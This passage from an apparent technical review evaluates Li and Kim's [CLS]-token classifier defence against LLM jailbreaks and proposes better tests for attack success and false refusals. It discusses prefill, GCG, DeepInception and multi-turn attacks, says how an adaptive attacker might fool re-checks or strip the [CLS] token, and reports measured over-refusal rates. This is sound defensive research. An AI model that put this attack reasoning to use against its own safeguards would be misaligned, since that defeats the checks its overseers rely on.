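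DPO resists both decoding attacks as well as the [CLS] system does, and Li and Kim acknowledge that it resists DeepInception better. DPO also needs no re-checks while the model writes. A developer who already uses DPO would therefore want to know how much the [CLS] token adds to a DPO model. Li and Kim say the two methods are compatible but report no results for a combined model.

The ALERT results are much less informative, even though the four ALERT attacks together contain about 31,000 prompts. Every malicious query in the fine-tuning data also came from ALERT, so these tests are close to the training data. Ordinary fine-tuning had already reduced the attack success rate to 0.4% or less, which left almost nothing for the classifier to improve.

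### Results on Mistral

Li and Kim also added the method to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which started out much less safe. The attack success rate fell from 82% to 10% on DeepInception, from 66% to 0% on GCG, and from 42.3% to 0.2% on direct AdvBench requests.

These comparisons don't include a Mistral model with the same fine-tuning but no classifier. The fine-tuning data contains about 14,800 refusals, which could explain most of the improvement on direct requests, since ordinary fine-tuning reduced the Llama model's ASR on those to 1.15%. The refusals are unlikely to explain the fall from 92.1% to 0.4% on prefilled AdvBench requests, because the same fine-tuning left the Llama model highly vulnerable to prefill attacks. It is hard to tell how much of the gain on DeepInception comes from the classifier.

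If the test used 50 prompts, as the rates suggest, the remaining 10% represents five successful attacks and is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 21%. An operator who expects disguised requests should plan for some of them to get through.

All of these models have about seven billion parameters, and Li and Kim tested none above ten billion, so how the method behaves in much larger models is unknown. A larger model might represent harm more clearly, which would help the classifier, but it might also follow disguised requests that a small model fails to understand.

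### Is it better than recovery training?

Qi and colleagues' recovery training teaches a model to switch to a refusal after a harmful opening. It is the most important comparison for the [CLS] system because it also targets shallow alignment but needs no extra computation at run time. The table gives the ASR in percent for prefill attacks on HEx-PHI.

| Tokens supplied | Official chat model | With recovery training | [CLS] system |
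|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 51.5 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 56.1 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 57.0 | 4.5 | 2.1 |

The [CLS] system is ahead at every length, but only its column comes from Li and Kim's experiments. They copied the other two from Qi and colleagues' paper. According to Li and Kim, Qi and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4 gave the answer the highest of five harmfulness scores, whereas Li and Kim also counted less extreme harm.

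That difference alone would make the table understate the [CLS] system's advantage, but other features of Li and Kim's procedure could lower its counts, so the net effect could go either way. The fix is to run both models' answers through the same judge.

The gap at 40 tokens is also small in absolute terms, at about 15 of 330 requests (4.5%) versus 7 (2.1%). With so few successes, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time if the two sets of answers were independent. The gap is in the same direction at all four lengths, but this adds only a little support because each length uses the same requests and models.

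The two defences also differed in their starting models and training data. Recovery training began with the official chat model and used 256 harmful examples, while the [CLS] system began with the base model and used about 14,800 malicious queries. The table therefore compares two finished systems and doesn't show which technique would improve a given model more.

The gap is wider for decoding attacks on HEx-PHI, at 11.3% versus 0%. Li and Kim scored these tests with a small classifier published with the attack instead of their usual judges, so this result also needs to be checked with a common judge.

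Li and Kim report no GCG results for the [CLS] system because they lacked the computing time to run the test. They offer a theoretical argument instead. Recovery training reduced GCG's attack success rate on the official chat model from 36.5% to 18.4% on HEx-PHI and from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench.

Their 0% on HarmBench should not be used to fill in the missing results. On the same official chat model, their version of GCG succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 65.6% in Qi and colleagues' AdvBench test. The two tests used different requests and judges, and their search may also have been weaker. A defence that stops every attack in the weaker test might still fail against some in the stronger one.

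### How the judges count a harmful answer

For most tests, Li and Kim screened every answer with a compressed version of Llama Guard 3, then used GPT-4 to check only the flagged answers. They added GPT-4 because Llama Guard sometimes flags refusals that repeat alarming words from the request. They also urge other researchers to stop detecting refusals by keywords.

*SAID* (2025) points out that keyword matching on an answer's opening words can count the answer as a refusal even when harmful content follows. This matters especially for the [CLS] system because it inserts an apology programmatically, so keyword matching would count its answer as a refusal whatever the model wrote next.

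GPT-4 reviews only the answers that Llama Guard flagged, so it can clear a safe answer flagged by mistake but can't catch a harmful one that Llama Guard missed. Li and Kim may lower the count of harmful answers further by telling GPT-4 that Llama Guard's verdicts "often mistakenly label safe content" and asking it to explain the likely mistake if it finds the answer safe. A neutral prompt would have hidden Llama Guard's verdict.

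On ordinary chat answers, the compressed guard should miss little harm. It catches 92.5% of harmful answers in its own benchmark, so if it detected 7 successful attacks, the real number would be about 7.6. It may miss more harm in nested stories and half-finished answers, which are less like that benchmark.

The guard may also undercount harm more for the [CLS] system than for the baseline models. The [CLS] system's answers can contain a harmful passage followed by a long apology, which the guard might judge safe as a whole, while a baseline model's harmful answer usually continues to the end. The guard also labelled the pretraining data for the Llama classifier, so the two could miss the same kinds of harm.

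Li and Kim reply that their procedure agreed with GPT-4 alone on 100% of their test data. This is good evidence that the first step loses little accuracy, provided the data included enough harmful answers of the difficult kinds. They do not report how many answers they tested or what type, and perfect agreement would be easy to reach if almost all were clear refusals. Perfect agreement is also surprising given the 92.5% figure, since a guard that misses 7.5% of harmful answers should sometimes disagree with an accurate judge. Either the test answers were easier, or GPT-4 also judged the missed ones harmless.

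### Does re-checking defeat optimised suffixes?

Li and Kim argue that re-checking disrupts GCG in particular. GCG finds one fixed suffix, but the [CLS] state changes as the answer grows, which they say breaks the signal the suffix depends on.

The 0% result fits this account, but the classifier may simply have flagged the harmful request in its first verdict, before any re-check. A GCG prompt normally contains the request in plain words, followed by the suffix. In the one GCG example that Li and Kim print, the answer begins with "Sorry", as it would if the first verdict had triggered the guiding phrase. They did not include GCG in their comparison of re-check schedules. Running the attack with only the first check would show whether re-checking contributes anything.

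Standard GCG optimises only the probability of a compliant answer, so its failure shows that a suffix chosen for that purpose doesn't also fool the classifier. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it, would look for text that both makes a compliant answer likely and fools the classifier. The changing [CLS] state doesn't prevent this in principle, because anyone with the model's weights can calculate it at each step, as the system does.

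Such an attack would probably be harder than ordinary GCG. The suffix must get a benign first verdict, and later re-checks read only the answer, so it can influence them only through the answer's words and internal states. But the trigger rule makes the attacker's task easier, because with $\tau = 3$ one benign verdict in every three keeps resetting the count. We can't determine by reasoning alone which effect is larger.

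*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that defences that looked robust against fixed attacks have repeatedly failed once attackers optimised against them. I would therefore treat the 0% as a result about standard GCG only, since it doesn't show how the system would fare against a determined attacker.

### What a rerun should add

As of October 2026, no independent team appears to have published a rerun of the [CLS] system. Feng and colleagues built a similar system, the safety bit, but their baseline was an ordinary fine-tuned model. The main results therefore rest on one team's experiments with two small models. A rerun should first reproduce the main table, stating $\tau$ and the re-check schedule for every test, and then test harder conditions.

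Harm that appears late in an answer is the most urgent case to test, because catching it is the main reason to re-check at all. In their prefill attacks, Li and Kim supplied at most 40 tokens, all at the start of the answer. They inserted harm later only in the cooking-question test, where they added a single sentence at the tenth step with the guiding phrase switched off. Later work uses much longer prefills, with 500 tokens in *J-Anchor* (2026) and up to 2,500 in *Any-Depth Alignment*.

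A tester could place harmful stretches of 40, 100 and 500 tokens after 0, 100 and 300 harmless tokens each, which gives nine conditions. For each condition, the tester would record whether the system interrupts and, if so, how many more tokens the model writes before it does. The test must use the schedule that the operator intends to deploy, because a good result with a check after every token doesn't show how well a tapering schedule works if its checks have stopped by token 300.

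Evaluations should also plot the classifier's accuracy against token position, separately for each model. *ForeSight* (2026) trained a classifier on the model's internal state at the first generated token and applied it unchanged to later tokens. The classifier stayed fairly accurate on Llama-3.1-8B but became less accurate at later positions on Qwen3-8B. A [CLS] classifier trained on queries also has to handle input that differs from its training data, and results from one model may not carry over to another.

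The supplied openings also need to vary. *INSEP* (2026) trains on 86 compliant openings and tests on different ones, so the defence can't succeed by memorising phrases. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) creates 23 openings for each harmful request.

A tester who tries many openings per request should report both the average success rate and the share of requests for which at least one opening works. If each of 23 openings had an independent 1% chance of success, the average would be 1%, but an attacker who tried them all would succeed on about 21% of requests. Real openings are not independent, so the tester has to measure this share directly.

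*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* also measures how much compliance the prefill itself causes, by subtracting the model's compliance rate without a supplied opening from its rate with one. This separates vulnerability to prefilling from a general willingness to help with harmful requests, but it can mislead when reported alone. Applying the same subtraction to Li and Kim's HEx-PHI figures gives $60.9 - 2.7 = 58.2$ points for the official Llama chat model and $90.9 - 49.7 = 41.2$ for the original Mistral. Mistral looks better by this measure only because it already complied with about half the requests before the attack.

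### Longer conversations

Li and Kim's benchmarks and fine-tuning data consist of single requests. Real users can spread a harmful aim over several messages that each look harmless. The [CLS] window drops the query after a benign first classification, so the classifier would have to rely on the answer tokens' internal states for information about what the user said earlier.

A multi-turn test should present the same harmful aims in one message, in three and in ten. It should log the verdict at every turn, because a system that detects the aim only in the final turn may already have supplied most of the information. Running each conversation twice, once with all earlier messages in the window and once without them, would show whether the short window causes any failures.

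The test should also continue after a refusal. The text before a late refusal stays in the conversation, and the user can ask the model to return to it in the next message. A single-turn test would count an answer that ended in a refusal as a success for the defence, even if the model would complete the task one message later.

### Attackers who know the defence

The adaptive part of the test must define what the attacker can access. For a hosted service, the attacker might know the design but see only the answers. In a harder test, the attacker would also have the weights and the re-check schedule, and would search for text that keeps the benign probability high. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* requires its attackers to know the defence they face, and marks the one defence that its researchers lacked the resources to test this way. Li and Kim's tables would be easier to interpret if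 they also marked defences that were not tested this way.

Someone who runs the model on their own machine can simply remove the [CLS] token, which returns the model to roughly the safety of ordinary fine-tuning, at least on direct requests. The prefill results therefore offer little assurance for a model whose weights anyone can download. They do matter for a hosted service that lets customers write the start of an answer, and they serve as a stand-in for other attacks that produce a compliant opening.

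Comparisons of defences also need equal attack budgets. An attacker with 1,000 attempts per request will usually succeed more often than one with ten, so testing with too few attempts can make a defence look stronger than it is. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compares defences under equal query budgets. Reporting the attack success rate after 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts would be even more useful, because a rate that is still rising suggests the test ended too soon.

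Testing against one attack family is not enough to rank defences. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* cites a comparison of 19 attacks against 9 defences and another of 9 attacks against 9 guardrails, and neither found a defence that was best against every attack. In Li and Kim's own results, the [CLS] system likewise did far better than DPO on prefill attacks but worse on nested stories.

### Judges and margins of error

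Changing the judge can change the result by more than the gap between two good defences. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), replacing a DeepSeek judge with GPT-4o-mini shifted the results by around 10%, although the method appeared to help under both judges. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) repeated one experiment with a second judge besides Llama Guard, and its method again had the best average safety. A ranking can therefore stay the same under a different judge even when the rates change, but a lead of two or three points needs checking with a second judge.

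At least one judge should have had no part in training the defence, and people should read a sample of the answers, including some that every automatic judge rated safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the guard flags 10 of 330 answers and a second judge confirms 7. The measured attack success rate (ASR) is 2.1%. If people then read 100 of the 320 unflagged answers and find 2 harmful ones, the best estimate is that 6.4 of the 320 are harmful. The ASR becomes $(7 + 6.4)/330 \approx 4.1\%$.

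The judges also need to give separate scores to the words the tester supplied, the text the model wrote before any refusal, and the text it wrote after. Otherwise they may count a harmful opening against a system that didn't write it, or overlook one that the system did write.

Each rate should come with a confidence interval. Li and Kim repeated their tests and report a standard deviation of zero for the [CLS] system at all four prefill lengths. That figure measures how much the result changes when the model answers the same requests again. It doesn't include the uncertainty from testing only 330 requests, which answering them again can't reduce. To include that uncertainty in the interval, a tester can resample whole requests, keeping all the answers to each request together.

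A comparison of two defences should also record which requests defeat each one. If one fails on 15 requests and the other on 7, with no request defeating both, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 13% of the time if the defences were equally strong. If five requests defeat both, only 12 requests separate the defences, with 10 defeating just the first and 2 just the second, and the probability falls to about 4%. This can't be calculated for recovery training and the [CLS] system because the published totals don't include how many requests defeated both.

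Without such paired results, a tester needs many more requests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 4.5% and 2.1% at the usual 5% significance level, the tester would have to try about 870 different requests on each system, more than two and a half times the size of HEx-PHI.

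## Measuring false refusals and lost usefulness

Attack tests cannot reveal false refusals, because a model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of 0%. A system that re-checks its answers needs a separate test on harmless requests, since every re-check is another chance to interrupt an answer by mistake. Li and Kim did not run such a test.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose each re-check has a probability $p$ of wrongly flagging harmless text, and the errors are independent. The probability of at least one false alarm in $n$ re-checks is

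$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A classifier that is right 99% of the time is close to useless if the system acts on its first alarm. With $p = 1\%$, the tapering schedule's 41 re-checks would flag about 34% of harmless answers, and 300 re-checks would flag about 95%.

If the classifier's errors are independent, requiring three malicious verdicts in a row would limit wrongful interruptions to about 0.03% of harmless answers. Three errors in a row would have a probability of one in a million, and such a run could begin at about 300 points in an answer with 300 re-checks.

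The real figure will be higher, because the errors aren't independent. When the classifier re-checks after every token, neighbouring ten-token windows share nine tokens, so a phrase that misleads it once will probably mislead it again. The table compares three invented patterns of error. In all of them, the classifier wrongly flags 1% of re-checks on average, and each answer has 300 re-checks.

| Pattern of false alarms | Answers interrupted with $\tau = 1$ | Answers interrupted with $\tau = 3$ |
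|---|---|---|
| Independent | 95% | 0.03% |
| A false alarm has a 60% chance of repeating at the next re-check | 70% | 35% |
| Only 2% of answers cause false alarms, at half of their re-checks | 2% | 2% |

In the second row, false alarms cluster together, so fewer answers contain any, but runs of three are over a thousand times more common than in the first row. In the third row, the trigger rule makes no difference because the classifier misjudges a few answers almost from start to finish. An operator therefore can't work out from the error rate per re-check how many answers the system will interrupt.

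The operator can estimate the rate of false refusals partway through an answer from logged verdicts. The system answers harmless requests with the guiding phrase switched off, and the operator records the longest run of malicious verdicts in each answer. The estimate is the share of answers whose longest run is at least $\tau$. The same log works for every value of $\tau$, but changing the threshold for a malicious verdict requires repeating the test, because in Li and Kim's design the verdicts determine which tokens the classifier reads next.

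The estimate must also include requests that the first verdict wrongly flags, since $\tau$ doesn't apply to that verdict. The operator must calculate any margin of error by resampling whole answers, because treating 300 overlapping re-checks as independent would make the estimate look far more precise than it is.

Cunningham and colleagues took a similar approach with the classifiers that guard Claude, running their final system on live traffic without letting it block anything. It flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. Some of those flags may have been correct, so the false alarm rate could be lower. However, these classifiers are designed to detect only help with weapons of mass destruction, and a classifier for every kind of harm could mistake many more harmless subjects for harmful ones.

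### What Li and Kim measured

Li and Kim report three usefulness scores for the Mistral model before and after adding their method. The model's score fell from 7.56 to 7.38 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions whose answers another model grades. It rose from 41.09% to 41.77% on the GSM8K mathematics problems and fell from 59.1% to 58.2% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. These changes are small, and the gain on GSM8K, about nine of its 1,319 problems, could easily be chance.

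They also compared both models with their original versions on ten tasks and on perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Test | Llama-2-7B, original | Llama-2-7B, [CLS] training | Mistral, original | Mistral, [CLS] training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, WikiText-2 | 5.48 | 5.58 | 5.97 | 5.72 |
| Perplexity, Penn Treebank | 21.24 | 21.49 | 21.52 | 19.49 |
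| ARC Challenge | 46.24 | 47.35 | 55.55 | 56.06 |
| ARC Easy | 76.30 | 76.94 | 81.36 | 82.49 |
| BoolQ | 77.70 | 79.08 | 85.41 | 85.54 |
| HellaSwag | 75.99 | 76.53 | 83.69 | 81.64 |
| OpenBookQA | 45.73 | 46.00 | 46.80 | 44.40 |
| PIQA | 79.10 | 78.94 | 81.12 | 82.10 |
| RTE | 61.11 | 61.01 | 71.12 | 70.04 |
| WinoGrande | 69.06 | 69.14 | 74.51 | 73.88 |
| GSM8K | 13.49 | 13.65 | 41.09 | 41.77 |
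| MMLU | 41.83 | 42.69 | 59.11 | 58.20 |

Averaged over the ten tasks, the Llama model gained 0.5 points and the Mistral model lost 0.4. This is good evidence that the training did little damage to the models' general abilities.

Li and Kim removed the [CLS] token from the input for these tests, so the results are not evidence about the running system. Without [CLS], the models have no classifier or guiding phrase, so they could not have misclassified a harmless request as harmful. The Mistral model's GSM8K and MMLU scores exactly match those in the main results table, which suggests that the main-table scores were also measured without [CLS]. MT-Bench is therefore the only usefulness score that might describe the full system, and Li and Kim don't specify whether [CLS] was present for it.

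Repeating the same tasks with [CLS] in place would help only a little. Most compare the probabilities the model gives to ready-made answers, so the model writes nothing that a re-check could interrupt.

Li and Kim did not evaluate the helpfulness of the Llama model, which has the strongest attack results, because they considered their training too limited to match Meta's official chat model. They warn that a high threshold or a $\tau$ of 1 could cause false refusals, but give no rate for any setting.

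A better evaluation would have each model write full answers to the same requests under three conditions: without [CLS], with [CLS] but no guiding phrase, and with the full system. Comparing the first two would show how attention to [CLS] changes the answers, and comparing the last two would show how much the interruptions reduce usefulness. The evaluation should also include the original model and a copy with ordinary fine-tuning as baselines, because fine-tuning can cause refusals by itself. When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned their 1B model on helpful answers alone, the share of harmless XSTest prompts it answered fell from 94.8% to 84.8%.

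### Harmless requests that sound harmful

XSTest, the usual test for over-refusal, contains 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones with similar wording. According to *CourtGuard* (2026), the labels probably contain few errors, but judges may reasonably disagree on a small group of sensitive prompts, such as some questions about privacy.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) notes that XSTest may be getting too easy for the best models. OR-Bench is much larger, with about 80,000 harmless prompts in 10 categories and 600 toxic prompts as a control. XSB, from *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), extends XSTest from 10 types of prompt to 12 and contains 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts. A companion set, MS-XSB, tests models in conversations with several turns.

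XSB's most useful feature for evaluating a system that can refuse late is its scoring, which separates full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. A [CLS] system might write two helpful paragraphs and then insert the guiding phrase. A scorer that checked only the opening words would miss that refusal, and a yes-or-no score would not show how much help the user received.

The scorer also has to recognise refusals with unfamiliar wording. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) used GPT-4o for this instead of keywords, and told it to count as a refusal a polite explanation that redirects the user. By this measure, a model fine-tuned on fixed refusals refused 9.2% of harmless XSTest prompts and 76.0% of harmful ones.

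Judges agree about false refusals much more than about harmful answers. In *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), the correlation between two judges' scores was 0.990 for false refusals but only 0.356 for compliance with harmful requests. An operator can therefore measure false refusals more reliably than attack success, so it is harder to excuse the lack of a false-refusal measurement for the [CLS] system.

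Some published false-positive rates need correcting before they are compared. *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, 2026) describes a system that checks the prompt using the model's own gradients and, if it detects harm, starts the answer with "Sorry, I can't". The paper reports a false-positive rate of 3.33% on XSTest for Llama-2-7B-Chat. But its precision of 92.39% and recall of 91% imply that the system wrongly flagged 15 prompts, which is 3.33% of all 450 prompts and 6.0% of the 250 harmless ones. Counting only harmless prompts raises the range across the paper's five models from 3.3–8.7% to 6.0–15.6%.

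*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* may contain the same error. Its over-refusal rates on XSTest, 4.22% for Llama-3-8B and 0.44% for Qwen-2.5-7B, match 19 and 2 refusals out of 450 prompts. The same counts out of 250 prompts would give rates of 7.6% and 0.8%.

The next table gives XSTest results for systems that read a safety signal from the model itself. ReFuse, from *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), protects diffusion language models, which refine many positions of an answer at once instead of writing from left to right. ReFuse combines a score for the prompt with a score for the response.

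| System | Model | Harmless prompts refused or flagged | Refused by the model without the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bit (Feng and colleagues) | Llama-3.2-1B | 67.2% | 5.2% |
| Gradient check (Chiniya and colleagues, corrected) | Llama-2-7B | 6.0% | Not comparable |
| Gradient check (Chiniya and colleagues, corrected) | Qwen3-1.7B | 15.6% | Not reported |
| Header probe (*Any-Depth Alignment*) | Gemma-2-9B | 0.4% flagged | 14.0% |
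| ReFuse (*Beyond the Prompt*) | A diffusion model | 15.6% | 12.2% |

The range is too wide to predict where the [CLS] system would fall. Its harmless and harmful training queries come from different datasets, as the safety bit's do, which is a reason to expect trouble. But the classifiers use different models and training, so the safety bit's 67.2% suggests a risk without predicting the [CLS] system's result.

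Results on ordinary benchmarks can't replace these tests. In *Beyond the Prompt*, two defences that change the prompt led to refusals on less than 1% of mathematics, science and programming questions on average. On XSTest, the same defences raised the refusal rate by 8.3 and 16.1 percentage points.

A classifier can also flag few XSTest prompts but many academic and programming questions, so an operator needs to test it on both. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that the guard model Llama Guard 4 flagged only 1.3% of harmless XSTest prompts, but 13.2% of MMLU questions, 7.6% of graduate-level science questions and 6.7% of programming problems.

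### Where a ten-token window may mislead

XSTest mostly uses short questions, so it tests the first verdict better than it tests re-checks late in a long answer. Those re-checks are a particular risk for the [CLS] system because, after a benign first verdict, the classifier attends only to the latest ten tokens.

| Request | Ten words from a harmless answer |
|---|---|
| A murder scene for a crime novel | "she slid the blade between his ribs and twisted until" |
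| How to store medicine with a toddler at home | "a lethal dose for a child may be as little" |
| Why a server needs a software update | "the attacker then sends a crafted packet to overflow the" |

Anyone who read only the right-hand column might flag all three passages. The request explains each one, but it is no longer in the window. The tokens' internal states may still reflect the request, but an operator can't assume this without testing it.

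A larger $\tau$ helps little here because it filters out only brief mistakes, and a murder scene can keep alarming words in the window for a hundred tokens. Keeping the request in the window is a more promising fix, but it could let a disguised request influence the classifier again. The operator should therefore test the classifier with and without the request in the window, on both attacks and harmless answers.

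Chiniya and colleagues give examples of false alarms on everyday subjects as well as dangerous ones. Their system refused to explain how to ask a roommate to move out, how to avoid pregnancy and how the US tax authority handles fraud. These prompts come from ToxicChat, a collection of real user requests. Few people writing a test by hand would think to include the roommate question. Chiniya and colleagues suggest adding harmless examples from such subjects to the reference set, which would move the decision boundary without retraining the model.

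A test for long answers should use real requests in fiction, medicine and computer security, with answers of roughly 100, 500 and 1,500 tokens. People who know each field should confirm that the requests and the uninterrupted answers are harmless. The evaluation should record where each interruption occurs and whether the user had already received what they needed. A story that stops one sentence before its end and a medical answer that stops before giving the dose are both partial refusals, but the medical one can be dangerous.

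Evaluators should also report results separately by subject. If 5% of a service's requests are medical and the system wrongly refuses 10% of them, those refusals add only half a percentage point to the overall false refusal rate, so the service could still meet a 1% limit.

### Choosing the threshold and $\tau$

An operator can set a classifier's thresholds according to the rate of false refusals that the service can tolerate. Cunningham and colleagues did this, allowing a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with a chatbot. Chiniya and colleagues instead chose the thresholds with the best F1 score. F1 depends on the proportion of harmful prompts in the test set, so a threshold chosen on a set that is nearly half harmful may cause too many refusals when almost all real requests are harmless.

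For the [CLS] system, the procedure could run as follows.

1. Set the limit on false refusals, for example 1% of harmless requests.
2. Collect harmless requests from the service's own traffic, including long answers and sensitive subjects.
3. Fix the re-check schedule and window sizes, because changing them changes the number of false alarms.
4. At each candidate threshold, run the system with the guiding phrase off, and record the first verdict and the longest run of malicious verdicts in each answer.
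5. Discard every pair of threshold and $\tau$ that exceeds the limit.
6. Test the remaining pairs on attacks and choose the one that stops the most harm early enough.
7. Confirm the false-refusal rate of the chosen pair on new harmless requests.

Suppose the operator collects 2,000 harmless requests. If the system's true rate of false refusals were 1%, it would refuse 20 of them on average, and 12 or fewer only about 4% of the time. The operator therefore accepts a pair only if it causes at most 12 false refusals. The counts below are invented, and each total includes the requests that the first verdict wrongly flagged.

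| Threshold | First verdict alone | $\tau = 1$ | $\tau = 2$ | $\tau = 3$ | $\tau = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 61 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 140 | 27 | 11 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 316 | 73 | 31 | 18 |

Five pairs of threshold and $\tau$ meet the limit. At a threshold of 0.3, two verdicts are enough to meet it, and waiting for three or four lets more harmful text through. The same reasoning rules out $\tau = 4$ at a threshold of 0.4. That leaves 0.3 with $\tau = 2$ and 0.4 with $\tau = 3$.

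The operator can't choose between these two pairs using false-refusal counts alone, because they differ in whether they require stronger evidence or more of it. The operator therefore also runs 500 attacks, including disguised requests and harm that begins late. If the first pair lets 60 attacks through and the second lets 35 through, with similar delays, the operator chooses the second pair, 0.4 with $\tau = 3$.

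The last step is to test the winning pair on 2,000 new requests, because the operator compared twelve pairs on the same requests and the winner may have looked good partly by chance. The pair passes if it causes 9 false refusals, but if it causes 14, the operator should choose a more lenient pair and test that on another new set.

No pair in this example passes at Li and Kim's threshold of 0.5. The first verdict alone accounts for 9 of the 12 permitted refusals, and no value of $\tau$ can reduce that number. A builder could set a separate, lower threshold for the first verdict, so that the model starts answering a doubtful request and the re-checks determine whether the answer is interrupted.

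To show with 95% confidence that its false refusal rate is below 0.1%, the system would have to answer about 3,000 harmless requests without a false refusal. XSTest is far too small for this, since even a perfect score on its 250 harmless prompts is compatible with a true rate of 1.2% on prompts of the same kind.
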